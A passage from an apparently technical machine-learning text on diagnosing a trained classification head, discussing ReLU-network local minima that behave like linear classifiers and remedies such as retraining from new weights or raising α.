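The third outcome is the least stable of the four, because the match may end with more labels, longer training or a different kind of photograph. It can also be a sign of failed training. Goldblum and colleagues prove that the training loss of a ReLU network has local minima at which the network gives the same outputs as a linear classifier on every training example. In their construction, large constant terms keep every unit on for all the training data. They started a deep network near such a point on CIFAR-10, and its loss fell only from 1.5702 to 1.5699, while a normally initialised network reached 0.0061. A head with a high training loss and units that are on for every photograph is probably in this situation, and it makes more sense to retrain it from new starting weights than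 to look for a theoretical explanation.

If the head matches neither model, someone who needs a predictable head can raise α, penalize distance from the starting weights, or shorten training, and then repeat the first check. These changes may lower accuracy, which can be measured only on held-out ratings.
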